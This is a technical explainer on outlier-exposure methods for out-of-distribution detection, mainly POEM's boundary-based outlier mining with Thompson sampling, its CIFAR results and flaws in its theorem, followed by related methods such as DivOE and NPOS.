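POEM gives the classifier a second output, the outlier logit $f_{\text{outlier}}(x)$. The sigmoid function converts this number into the probability that $x$ is an outlier:

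$$p(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_{\text{outlier}}(x)}}$$

The boundary score is minus the absolute value of the logit:

$$G(x) = -\,|f_{\text{outlier}}(x; w^*)|$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the true weights of the second output, which POEM has to estimate.

Solving the first equation for the logit gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. At even odds, the logit is 0 and the score reaches its maximum of 0. A logit of +1 corresponds to an outlier probability of 73% and a score of −1, and a logit of +3 to a probability of 95% and a score of −3. A logit of −3 corresponds to a probability of 5%, but the score is again −3 because the absolute value removes the sign, which indicates the side of the boundary.

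Suppose the features are one-dimensional. ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and equally many outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. The outlier logit is then the log of the outlier density divided by the ID density, which is $4x - 8$. It is zero at $x=2$, halfway between the two means. At $x=3$ it is 4, which gives an outlier probability of 98%.

A high boundary score means that the two groups are equally probable at a point, but the point can still be far from the ID data. If every example also had a second coordinate with the same distribution in both groups, that coordinate would cancel out of the ratio. The point (2, 100) would then get the maximum score of 0 despite lying far from all the data.

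The absolute value also distinguishes POEM from NTOM, which sorts the pool by outlier probability and starts with the lowest. For example, if four pool images have outlier logits of −4, −0.5, +0.3 and +5, NTOM without skipping picks the image at −4 first, whereas POEM picks the one at +0.3 and then the one at −0.5. If the image at −4 is a near-duplicate of a training image, it should be passed over, and POEM does this without a user-set fraction $q$. But the image could equally be a real outlier that the network misclassifies as in-distribution with high confidence. POEM would still rank it low, even though it would be very useful for training.

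### One epoch, step by step

Ming and colleagues trained a DenseNet-101 for 100 epochs. Its two outputs share one feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the outlier logit is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top\phi(x)$. Before the first epoch, POEM draws $w$ at random from a Gaussian centred on zero, so the first selection is more or less arbitrary. Each epoch then runs as follows:

1. POEM takes 400,000 random images from the auxiliary dataset, a downsampled version of ImageNet. It computes the feature vector of each and the estimated boundary score $-|w^\top\phi(x)|$.
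2. It keeps the 50,000 images with the highest scores, as many as there are ID training images.
3. The network trains for one epoch on the ID images and the selected outliers, with 64 of each in a batch. The loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, with the selected outliers in place of random ones.
4. The new feature vectors enter a queue that holds 200,000 vectors from the last four epochs, and the oldest ones leave it.
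5. POEM refits the outlier logit to the vectors in the queue by Bayesian linear regression and draws a new $w$ from the result.

(In one place the paper describes the queue as the set from which POEM picks its outliers. The pseudocode picks them from the pool of 400,000, which makes more sense.)

The weights $w$ only determine which images the network trains on. They don't enter the loss, and at test time the detector compares the energy with a threshold without using the outlier logit. An image can therefore lie on the boundary according to its outlier logit and still have an energy that incurs no penalty. Both numbers depend on the same features, so large mismatches should be rare, but the method doesn't prevent them.

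Ming and colleagues illustrate the process with three Gaussian classes in the plane and outliers scattered uniformly around them, at least two standard deviations from every class centre. At epoch 4, the selected outliers still include many distant points. By epoch 30, most of them lie around the edges of the classes, and the region the classifier accepts as ID has tightened accordingly.

### A posterior over boundaries

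Bayesian regression returns a posterior, a probability distribution over the values of $w$ that are plausible given the data, where ordinary regression would return one best estimate. The regression needs a target logit for every vector in the queue. POEM uses +3 for auxiliary outliers and −3 for ID images, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 95% and 5%. Targets of exactly 100% and 0% would require infinite logits.

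Let the columns of $\Phi$ be the stored feature vectors and $y$ the list of their targets. With a Gaussian prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the targets, the posterior has a closed form:

$$\Sigma_p = \sigma^{-2}\,\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}\,\Sigma_p^{-1}\Phi y,\; \Sigma_p^{-1}\big)$$

$\Sigma_p$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the posterior covariance, although the paper and the slides for Ming and colleagues' conference talk call it the "posterior covariance matrix". The formula for $w$ is correct because it uses $\Sigma_p^{-1}$ as the covariance. Using $\Sigma_p$ itself as the covariance would make the uncertainty grow with every observation, when it should shrink.

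For example, suppose the features have two dimensions, the prior covariance is the identity matrix $I$ and the noise variance is 1. The queue contains one ID vector (2, 0) with target −3 and one outlier (0, 2) with target +3. Then $\Phi\Phi^\top = 4I$ and $\Sigma_p = 5I$, so the posterior covariance is $0.2\,I$. The vector $\Phi y$ is (−6, 6), and multiplying it by 0.2 gives a posterior mean of (−1.2, 1.2). Each weight has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45.

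Two pool images now compete for selection, with feature vectors (1, 1) and (1.5, 1):

| Weights used | Logit of (1, 1) | Score | Logit of (1.5, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (−1.2, 1.2) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| One draw (−0.8, 1.4) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

With the mean weights, (1, 1) lies exactly on the boundary and scores highest. The drawn weights shift the boundary slightly, so (1.5, 1) scores highest instead. This draw is not unusual, since both weights lie within one standard deviation of the mean. About a third of draws from this posterior give (1.5, 1) the highest score.

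Thompson sampling means drawing one model from the posterior and acting as if it were true. It was developed for problems such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never find out that another is better. Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each machine with roughly the probability that it is the best. In POEM, the pool images correspond to the machines and their boundary scores to the payouts. NTOM's greedy selection is like always playing the machine with the best record.

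The outlier logit has no constant term in the paper's formulas, so doubling a feature vector doubles its logit. If two images have feature vectors that point in the same direction, the one with the shorter vector always scores higher, and a vector close to zero scores near the maximum whatever its direction. POEM may therefore favour images that activate the network's features only weakly, whether or not they lie between ID data and outliers. Ming and colleagues do not discuss this.

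### A reward that nobody observes

The analogy with slot machines is imperfect because a gambler sees the payout after each play, whereas nobody can measure how close a selected image was to the true boundary. POEM gives every selected outlier the same target of +3 (plus assumed noise), however near or far it is. Ming and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the true probabilities are unavailable but argue that the procedure still works. Each new selection lies between the ID data and the outliers already in the queue, so the estimated boundary moves towards the ID data from one epoch to the next.

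To see this in the example, suppose POEM selects (1, 1), whose logit under the posterior mean was 0, and adds it to the queue with target +3. The posterior mean changes to about (−0.77, 1.63), and the logit of (1, 1) rises to 0.86. The boundary now passes through about (2.1, 1) instead of (1, 1), so it is much closer in direction to the ID vector (2, 0). A candidate at (2, 1) would now score −0.09 and be the obvious next choice.

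If (1, 1) were an ID image hidden in the pool, the boundary would move in the same way and cut into the ID data. The ID vectors in the queue, with their targets of −3, counteract this shift, so a few hidden ID images should do little harm. A pool with many of them could be a problem, and the paper does not deliberately test such a pool.

Ming and colleagues also justify Thompson sampling by its theoretical guarantees, which limit how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. They prefer it to upper confidence bounds, which rank options by an optimistic estimate and require the user to decide how optimistic to be. The guarantees make the choice of algorithm reasonable but don't prove much about POEM itself. They apply to learners that observe a noisy version of the reward, whereas POEM observes only labels, and they don't cover features that change after every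 epoch, as POEM's do.

### How much the draws explore

With two observations, the posterior is wide, so the draws differ widely. The real queue holds 200,000 vectors. If the two observations in the example each occurred 100,000 times, the standard deviation of each weight would fall from 0.45 to about 0.0016. Every draw would nearly equal the mean, and (1, 1) would rank above (1.5, 1) every time.

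Real features have many more dimensions, and the posterior stays wide in directions where the stored vectors hardly vary. Images that differ from the queue in those directions would still get noticeably different scores from one draw to the next, which is useful exploration. The amount of exploration depends on the prior covariance $\Sigma$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a larger $\sigma^2$ makes each observation count for less. The paper gives no values for either, and it presents the lack of extra settings, apart from the prior, as an advantage of Thompson sampling. But the README of the POEM code repository, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, recommends tuning both variances for each ID dataset.

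### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ming and colleagues compared POEM with methods that use random outliers and with NTOM, all on DenseNet-101 and with the same auxiliary dataset. Every method that trains on outliers used 50,000 of them per epoch. FPR95 is the average over six OOD test sets, and the standard deviations for POEM come from five training runs:

| Method | Outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
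|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | none | 28.53% | 94.39% | 65.87% | 74.05% |
| Outlier exposure | random | 9.66% | 94.12% | 19.54% | 74.25% |
| Energy loss | random | 4.62% | 92.92% | 19.25% | 72.39% |
| NTOM | greedy | 4.38% | 94.11% | 19.96% | 73.86% |
| POEM | posterior draw | 2.54 ± 0.56% | 93.49% | 15.14 ± 1.16% | 73.41% |

POEM's FPR95 is 42% lower than that of NTOM, the next-best method in the table, on CIFAR-10 and 24% lower on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the absolute difference is more than three times POEM's standard deviation. The AUROC values are closer, at 99.40% for POEM and 99.08% for NTOM on CIFAR-10, and 97.79% and 96.29% on CIFAR-100.

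POEM's accuracy on familiar images is slightly lower than NTOM's and about 0.6 to 0.9 points below that of a classifier trained without outliers. Using the energy loss with random outliers reduces accuracy more than POEM does, so mining recovers some of the lost accuracy. The paper doesn't explain why, and the reason isn't obvious.

SSD+, which trains for 400 epochs with a different loss and no outliers, reached an FPR95 of 7.22% on CIFAR-10, better than outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 38.32%, about twice that of any method in the comparison that trained on outliers.

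The training set-up matters much more than the mining, at least on CIFAR-100. The energy loss with random outliers scores 19.25% here, while Liu and colleagues reported 47.6% on the same six test sets. The network, the auxiliary images and the length of training all changed, so we don't know how much each contributed to the 28-point improvement. Choosing outliers by boundary score improved the result by another 4 points.

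### What the mining adds and what the loss adds

POEM differs from NTOM in its loss as well as in its mining, since NTOM trains an extra outlier class and uses no energy loss. To separate the two effects, Ming and colleagues also combined POEM's mining with NTOM's loss:

| Mining | Loss | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (NTOM) | $K+1$ outputs | 4.38% | 19.96% |
| POEM | $K+1$ outputs | 2.81% | 17.11% |
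| Random | energy | 4.62% | 19.25% |
| POEM | energy | 2.54% | 15.14% |

On CIFAR-100, replacing NTOM's greedy mining with POEM's lowers FPR95 by 2.85 points, and switching to the energy loss lowers it by another 1.97, so the mining accounts for roughly three fifths of POEM's lead over NTOM. On CIFAR-10, the mining accounts for 1.57 of the 1.84 points. The paper gives no spread for the version that combines POEM's mining with NTOM's loss. If its results vary as much as POEM's, the 0.27-point effect of the loss on CIFAR-10 is too small to distinguish from chance.

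Ming and colleagues tried NTOM with $q=0$ and $q=0.125$, and the table shows the better of the two, so a badly chosen setting did not hurt NTOM's results here. With $q=0.125$, FPR95 rose to 7.21% on CIFAR-10 and 23.06% on CIFAR-100, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for a reduced ImageNet pool.

The table has no row for greedy mining with the energy loss, which would show whether the energy loss alone is enough to make NTOM perform well. More seriously, the paper doesn't isolate the effect of Thompson sampling. POEM's mining differs from NTOM's both in ranking images by the absolute value of the logit and in using a random draw of the weights. Ranking images by the posterior mean would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. The mixed version doesn't help, because the paper says only that it takes the outlier logit from the extra class output,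 which leaves it unclear where a posterior draw would come in. The results support POEM's mining method as a whole but don't show that exploration is what makes it work, which is the paper's central claim.

A later comparison also found a smaller advantage for POEM. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) reports that fine-tuned networks had an FPR95 of 26.50% with POEM and 27.58% with NTOM on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the values were nearly equal (17.81% and 17.76%).

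### Pool size, number of outliers and training time

When Ming and colleagues halved the pool to 200,000 images, POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.54% to 4.23%, almost as high as NTOM's 4.38% with the full pool, so most of POEM's advantage was lost. They still concluded that POEM is "insensitive" to pool size, and its AUROC did hardly change, falling from 99.40% to 99.29%. The rise in FPR95 is expected if selection matters. With half the pool, POEM has to keep one image in four instead of one in eight to reach the same 50,000, so it has to accept images farther from the boundary.

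The ranking stayed the same when the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, FPR95 averaged over five runs was 1.56% for POEM, 3.27% for NTOM, 3.38% for the energy loss with random outliers and 4.33% for outlier exposure. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicates of CIFAR images in this auxiliary dataset. POEM's good result fits the idea that the absolute value in its boundary score keeps it from selecting such images, but Ming and colleagues did not check the selected outliers for duplicates.

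Using more random outliers was not enough to match POEM's FPR95, at least on CIFAR-100. Tripling their number under the energy loss lowered FPR95 only from 19.25% to 19.19% and raised AUROC from 96.68% to 97.18%, while training time increased from 5.0 to 8.9 hours.

POEM takes 10.3 hours, about twice as long as the energy loss with random outliers and 40% longer than NTOM (7.4 hours). Its detection performance levels off around epoch 80, so Ming and colleagues tried stopping the mining and the posterior updates early while ordinary training continued. This cut the time to 7.9 hours and lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 97.79% to 97.33%. They do not report the FPR95 of this version.

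POEM depends on a large and varied pool of outlier images. Ming and colleagues say that outlier exposure may be unsuitable when the available images are few or very different from the ID data. In that case, they suggest synthesising outliers, for example with VOS.

### Discrepancies in the published settings and results

Anyone reproducing POEM will run into three oddities in the paper. The first is in the margins of the energy loss, which Ming and colleagues give as $m_{\text{in}} = -7$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -25$ and describe as the defaults of Liu and colleagues. With these values, a network that gave every image an energy of −15 would have zero energy loss without separating in-distribution images from outliers.

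With the two values exchanged, an ID image at −15 would incur a penalty of $10^2 = 100$ and an outlier at −15 a penalty of $8^2 = 64$, and training would push the two apart. The exchanged values are also close to the best margins that Liu and colleagues found, which were −23 and −5 for CIFAR-10 and −27 and −5 for CIFAR-100. The mistake probably came from the main text of Liu and colleagues' paper, which has the same reversal. The README doesn't mention the margins, so it can't be used to confirm that the printed values are reversed, but the low error rates would be hard to explain if the network had been trained with them as printed.

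The second oddity is that POEM has two different results on CIFAR-100. The main comparison gives an average FPR95 of 15.14%, but an appendix table that breaks the results down by test set averages 12.06%. On CIFAR-10 the two nearly agree, at 2.54% and 2.55%. The appendix table uses the trained networks that Ming and colleagues released, which they describe in the README as tuned. They also recommend training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, but used 100 in the paper. Longer training, tuned variances or both could explain the difference. The 15.14% figure is the one to compare with the other methods, which were also trained for 100 epochs.

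The third is in the same appendix table, where two columns appear to have changed places:

| Test set | POEM, CIFAR-10 | POEM, CIFAR-100 | Energy loss (Liu and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | Energy loss (Liu and colleagues), CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-crop | 13.36% | 49.85% | 1.67% | 16.04% |
| Places365 | 1.47% | 5.92% | 9.00% | 51.23% |

LSUN-crop consists of crops from the LSUN scenes, and Places365 also contains scene photographs. Liu and colleagues found Places365 harder than LSUN-crop for all six methods they tested on CIFAR-10 and for five of the six on CIFAR-100, the exception being the Mahalanobis distance, which failed almost completely on both test sets. POEM's table shows the opposite pattern for both ID datasets, and exchanging the two columns would make it match. The columns were probably swapped, but the README doesn't confirm this, as it only explains how to download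 the test sets and run the evaluation.

The averages are the same either way, but the results vary widely between test sets. On CIFAR-100, the released network accepts none of the images from LSUN-resize and iSUN as in-distribution, but accepts about half of those from the hardest set. That set accounts for more than two thirds of the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 and nearly nine tenths on CIFAR-10.

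## What POEM's theorem proves about near-boundary outliers

Ming and colleagues support choosing outliers near the boundary with both experiments and a theorem. They present the theorem as a result about sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. It shows that a guarantee on the detector's error improves as the selected outliers approach the boundary. But it doesn't compare selected outliers with random ones, and in the theorem's own model, random outliers work better.

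### The model

ID feature vectors follow a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$ in $d$ dimensions, and outliers follow $\mathcal{N}(-\mu, \sigma^2 I)$. Both groups have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, so if they are equally common, the boundary between them is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to $\mu$.

The outlier logit is the log of the outlier density divided by the ID density:

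$$f_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert x+\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{2\,x\cdot\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The boundary score is therefore $G(x) = -2\,|x\cdot\mu|/\sigma^2$. The paper's appendix has the wrong sign for the logit, but this doesn't affect the score because $G$ uses the logit's absolute value. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the centre of the outlier cloud has a score of −18, and any point on the boundary plane has a score of 0.

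The detector is a linear classifier that accepts $x$ as ID if $\hat\theta\cdot x > 0$. Its weights are half the difference between the mean of $n$ ID examples and the mean of $n$ outliers:

$$\hat\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{x}_{\text{in}} - \bar{x}_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Because the two clouds mirror each other, the classifier rejects ID inputs exactly as often as it accepts outliers. Both error rates equal $Q(r)$, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal ratio

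$$r = \frac{\mu\cdot\hat\theta}{\sigma\,\lVert\hat\theta\rVert}$$

Only the direction of $\hat\theta$ matters. If $\hat\theta$ points along $\mu$, the ratio reaches its maximum of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$. In the example this is 3, which gives an error of 0.13%.

### The bound and its proof

Theorem 6.1 assumes that $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$ is much larger than 1 and that the selected outliers have an average boundary score of at least $-\epsilon$. The proof also takes $\epsilon$ to be at most 1. Then, with high probability,

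$$r \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\epsilon}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

The numerator comes from a lower bound on $\mu\cdot\hat\theta$. Its first term is the contribution of the ID examples, and the second allows for chance variation in their mean. The outliers contribute nothing positive because they lie close to the boundary plane, so their mean has almost no component along $\mu$. The term with $\epsilon$ allows for the possibility that this mean could fall slightly on the ID side. The denominator comes from an upper bound on the length of $\hat\theta$.

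As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the lower bound on $r$ rises and the upper bound on the error falls. Ming and colleagues therefore conclude that mining outliers with high boundary scores helps.

With $d = 100$, $n = 50$, and again $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, moving $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0 raises the bound on $r$ from 0.50 to 0.57, so the guaranteed maximum error falls from 31% to 28%. The actual error with outliers on the boundary is about 0.6%. The guarantee is so loose that we can infer little about the actual error from a three-point change in it.

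The proof also contains errors. The final formula is missing a factor of $\sigma$ in the denominator. For $\sigma = 10$, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 100$ and the same $d$ and $n$, it gives a lower bound of about 34 on a ratio that can't exceed 10. Another step uses a tail bound under which a chi-squared variable with 100 degrees of freedom would exceed 101 less than once in 250,000 draws, but it does so nearly half the time. The inequality still holds in the example with $\sigma = 1$, because the bound is loose enough to remain true despite these errors.

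### Random outliers in the same model

Showing that mining helps requires comparing $n$ near-boundary outliers with $n$ random ones. Ming and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it takes only a few lines of algebra in their model.

The mean of $n$ vectors misses the true centre by a random error with variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate. Half the difference of two such means has an error variance of $\sigma^2/(2n)$, so over $d$ coordinates the squared length of the error is about $\sigma^2 d/(2n)$. With random outliers, the true centres are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, half their difference is $\mu$, and

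$$r_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \dfrac{\sigma^2 d}{2n}}}$$

Outliers on the boundary plane are centred on the origin instead. Half the difference of the centres is now only $\mu/2$, while the random error is practically the same size:

$$r_{\text{boundary}} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \dfrac{\sigma^2 d}{2n}}} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \dfrac{2\sigma^2 d}{n}}}$$

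The second ratio is always lower. To reach the same accuracy, the classifier would need four times as many examples of both kinds, so near-boundary outliers increase the sample complexity. The classifier's direction is set by the line between two estimated centres, and a given error tilts that line more when the centres are closer together.

The same algebra covers other selections. The table uses the numbers from the example and gives the average position of the outliers along $\mu$, where 0 is the boundary and +3 the centre of the ID data:

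| 50 outliers chosen | Average position | Signal ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest eighth of the pool | −4.65 | 2.90 | 0.19% |
| At random | −3 | 2.85 | 0.22% |
| Nearest eighth of the pool | −1.35 | 2.73 | 0.32% |
| On the boundary | 0 | 2.50 | 0.63% |

The error rises steadily as the outliers get closer to the boundary. It also rises when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID data, from an FPR95 of about 0.003% with random outliers to about 0.04% with outliers on the boundary.

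POEM keeps one pool image in eight, as in the third row. In this model, the outliers it keeps have an average boundary score of about −8, far below the theorem's minimum of −1. Only about one outlier in 650 lies within a sixth of a standard deviation of the boundary plane, so a selection that meets the condition would need a much larger pool.

Even the proof's method gives a better guarantee for random outliers than for selected ones. The same steps, applied to random outliers, give a bound on $r$ of 1.15, twice the best bound for selected outliers, and guarantee an error of at most 13% instead of 28%.

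### The same bound in DivOE

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* reuses POEM's theorem for its own method, DivOE, which alters the pixels of auxiliary outliers so that the classifier scores them as more like in-distribution data. Its Theorem 3.1 has the same Gaussian model, classifier and bound, including the missing $\sigma$. The only change is that $\alpha - \tau(\epsilon)$ replaces $\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is now the strength of the alteration, and $\tau$ increases with $\epsilon$. Stronger alterations therefore raise the bound.

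The theorem has the same gap, since it doesn't compare altered outliers with unaltered ones. It also assumes that the alteration moves outliers towards the boundary by a certain amount, whereas POEM selects for closeness directly.

Following the theorem in practice would mean altering every outlier. In an experiment from the same paper, doing so on CIFAR-100 raised FPR95 to 43.18%, compared with 27.67% for ordinary outlier exposure, while altering half of the outliers lowered it to 24.80%. On CIFAR-10, the three values were 22.05%, 13.76% and 11.66%. The paper attributes the failure of full alteration to a loss of diversity, which the theorem can't represent because it models outliers as a single cloud.

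### Learners that depend on the nearest examples

POEM's selection may still be a good idea, because a trained network, unlike a classifier built from two means, doesn't give every example the same weight. Under the energy loss that POEM uses, an outlier whose energy is already above the margin has no effect.

Suppose, for example, that ID data fill the interval from 0 to 1 and a pool of 1,000 outliers is scattered evenly between 1 and 11. The learner places its threshold halfway between the highest ID example and the lowest outlier in its training set. With ten random outliers, the lowest is at about 1.91 on average, so the threshold is about 1.45 and the detector wrongly accepts 4.5% of outliers. With the ten nearest outliers, the threshold is about 1.005 and the detector accepts only 0.05%. Training on the whole pool would give the same threshold, so selection helps here by reducing the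 number of training outliers needed from 1,000 to ten.

Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, draw a similar connection. Their method trains more often on auxiliary outliers near the boundary, and they liken such hard examples to support vectors, the examples nearest a support vector machine's boundary, which alone determine it. They measure closeness to the boundary by the logarithm of $p(\text{ID}\mid x)\cdot p(\text{outlier}\mid x)$, up to a constant and a scale factor. This product is largest when both probabilities are one half, and it falls as the outlier logit moves away from zero in either direction. Given the same probabilities, their measure ranks examples in the same order as POEM's boundary score.

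Picking the examples that a model is least sure about is also a standard strategy in active learning, where a learner chooses which unlabelled examples to have labelled. In the textbook case, the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and every label is correct. A learner that always requests the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval locates the threshold to within 0.001 after ten labels, whereas one that picks examples at random needs on the order of 1,000.

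This result doesn't carry over directly to POEM. In active learning, labeling the chosen example reveals which side of the threshold it is on. POEM treats every pool image as an outlier, so the label is fixed in advance, and the main thing POEM can save is training time. The large saving also depends on clean labels near the boundary. In the model of Theorem 6.1, the ID and outlier clouds overlap, and a point on the boundary is equally likely to be either.

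### Closeness is not enough without coverage

The theorem that Chen and colleagues proved for NTOM and ATOM is better suited to mining, because only a small fraction $\nu$ of its pool lies near the ID data and the far-away outliers can't improve the detector. But it also requires near outliers on every side. It assumes they lie on a sphere around the ID data, with a density everywhere at least $\eta$ times that of a uniform distribution, and the number of auxiliary examples needed grows with $1/\eta^2$. If one side of the ID data has no outliers nearby, $\eta$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

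Even with full coverage, the required number of auxiliary examples can be enormous, because it contains a factor of $e^{C\gamma^4}$, where $\gamma$ is the margin between ID and OOD data. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, this factor is $e^{100C}$, or about $10^{43}$ if the constant $C$ is 1. When the near outliers are spread perfectly evenly, a simpler estimator needs only about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ auxiliary examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\nu$ is the fraction of the pool near the boundary. In the same example, this is 100,000 if $\nu$ is a tenth.

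Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, focus on coverage alone. Their first theorem bounds a detector's test error by a sum that includes its training error, the network's complexity and a term for the mismatch between auxiliary outliers and real OOD inputs. The mismatch term measures the largest disagreement between the best detector for the test data and any detector that is ideal on the training mixture.

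For example, if all the auxiliary outliers are animals, a detector that rejects animals but accepts textures can be ideal in training and still fail badly in use. Adding textures to the outliers rules out that detector. The second theorem generalises this by showing that if a new outlier set contains everything in the old one plus further semantic groups, its error bound is no higher.

Like Ming and colleagues, Yao and colleagues compare bounds on the error, so their theorem doesn't guarantee a lower error either. It also assumes the network is flexible enough that a detector ideal for the larger set is ideal for the smaller one too. With a less flexible network, better performance on textures might mean worse performance on animals.

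POEM's theorem doesn't support outlier mining. POEM selects images from a pool, and if the selection drops whole groups of images, the bound for the selected set can't be lower than the bound for the full pool. However, the theorem doesn't account for closeness to the boundary at all, and a network can process only a limited number of images in training.

Experiments by Yao and colleagues support the importance of coverage. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, they first reduced the number of auxiliary images while keeping all 1,000 categories, and the detection performance of the methods they tested stayed fairly stable. They then kept 10% of the images and reduced the number of categories, and every method performed significantly worse.

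## Synthesis without a Gaussian assumption (NPOS, 2023)

VOS places its outliers in the tails of fitted Gaussians, so they may end up in the wrong places if a class's features aren't Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't fit Gaussians. It takes the ID feature vectors on the outskirts of each class, adds random noise to them and keeps the noisy copies that land farthest from the ID data.

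### The k-NN distance

NPOS measures how far out a vector lies by its k-NN distance, the distance to its $k$-th nearest ID feature vector. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) had used this distance as a detection score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They first divide every feature vector by its length, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, which puts all vectors on the unit hypersphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest ID vector to $z$, then

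$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A vector with a large k-NN distance has few close neighbours, so the density around it is low. The distance therefore ranks vectors by density without assuming any shape for the distribution.

Sun and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of vectors per class, such a test can reject the assumption even when the departures from it are harmless, so a comparison of detectors is more informative. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for the k-NN distance and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes Gaussians. But the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five test sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%). Its average was worse because it did very badly on the two sets of scenes, LSUN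 and Places365.

### Compact classes on a hypersphere

Distances to neighbours are more useful if each class forms a tight group, so NPOS also changes the classification loss. Each class has a prototype $\mu_j$, a vector that represents its centre, and the logit $f_j(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between $h(x)$ and $\mu_j$. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$R_{\text{closed}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)/(\tau \lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/(\tau \lVert f\rVert)}}$$

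Here $\lVert f\rVert$ is the length of the logit vector, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences between logits. The loss is contrastive because it depends on how much closer an image is to its own prototype than to the others. With two classes and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.0005 for an image with cosines of 0.9 to its own prototype and 0.2 to the other. With cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.25, and training pulls the image towards its own prototype.

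For networks trained from scratch, each prototype is a moving average of its class's normalised feature vectors. CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, uses prototypes in the same way. It combines a similar compactness loss with a dispersion loss that pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, and it trains without outliers.

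### One training step

NPOS starts with the classification loss alone and adds outliers partway through training. Each step then runs as follows:

1. NPOS adds the feature vectors of the current batch to a queue for each class.
2. It computes the k-NN distance of every vector in a queue to the others in the same class. The $m$ vectors with the largest distances become the boundary points.
3. Around each boundary point $b$, it draws $p$ candidates from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(b, \sigma^2 I)$.
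4. Of these candidates, it keeps the one with the largest k-NN distance to the ID data.
5. It updates the network on $R_{\text{closed}} + \alpha R_{\text{open}}$, and then updates the prototypes.

The second loss, $R_{\text{open}}$, is a logistic loss like that of VOS and separates ID vectors from virtual outliers, but $\phi$ takes the whole feature vector as input instead of only the energy. Tao and colleagues call this level-set estimation because the boundary where $\phi$ changes sign should follow a contour of constant ID density. NPOS does not use $\phi$ at test time but uses the softmax confidence computed from the cosines, so the outliers can improve detection only by changing the features.

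NPOS uses "nearest neighbour" and "boundary" loosely in its CIFAR settings. Each queue holds 600 vectors, $k$ is 300 and $m$ is 200, so the $k$-th neighbour is about halfway down the list of neighbours and a third of the class counts as boundary. If a class formed three separate clumps of 200 vectors, the 300th neighbour would always lie in another clump. Vectors facing the gaps between clumps would rank low, so NPOS would start few outliers there even though the gaps are empty.

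### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that $k=2$ and a queue holds the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), ignoring normalisation. The first four each have a k-NN distance of 1. The fifth has a distance of 1.12, so with $m=1$ it becomes the boundary point.

NPOS now draws two candidates around (2, 0.5):

| Noise | Candidate | k-NN distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.64 | rejected |
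| (1, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 2.00 | kept |

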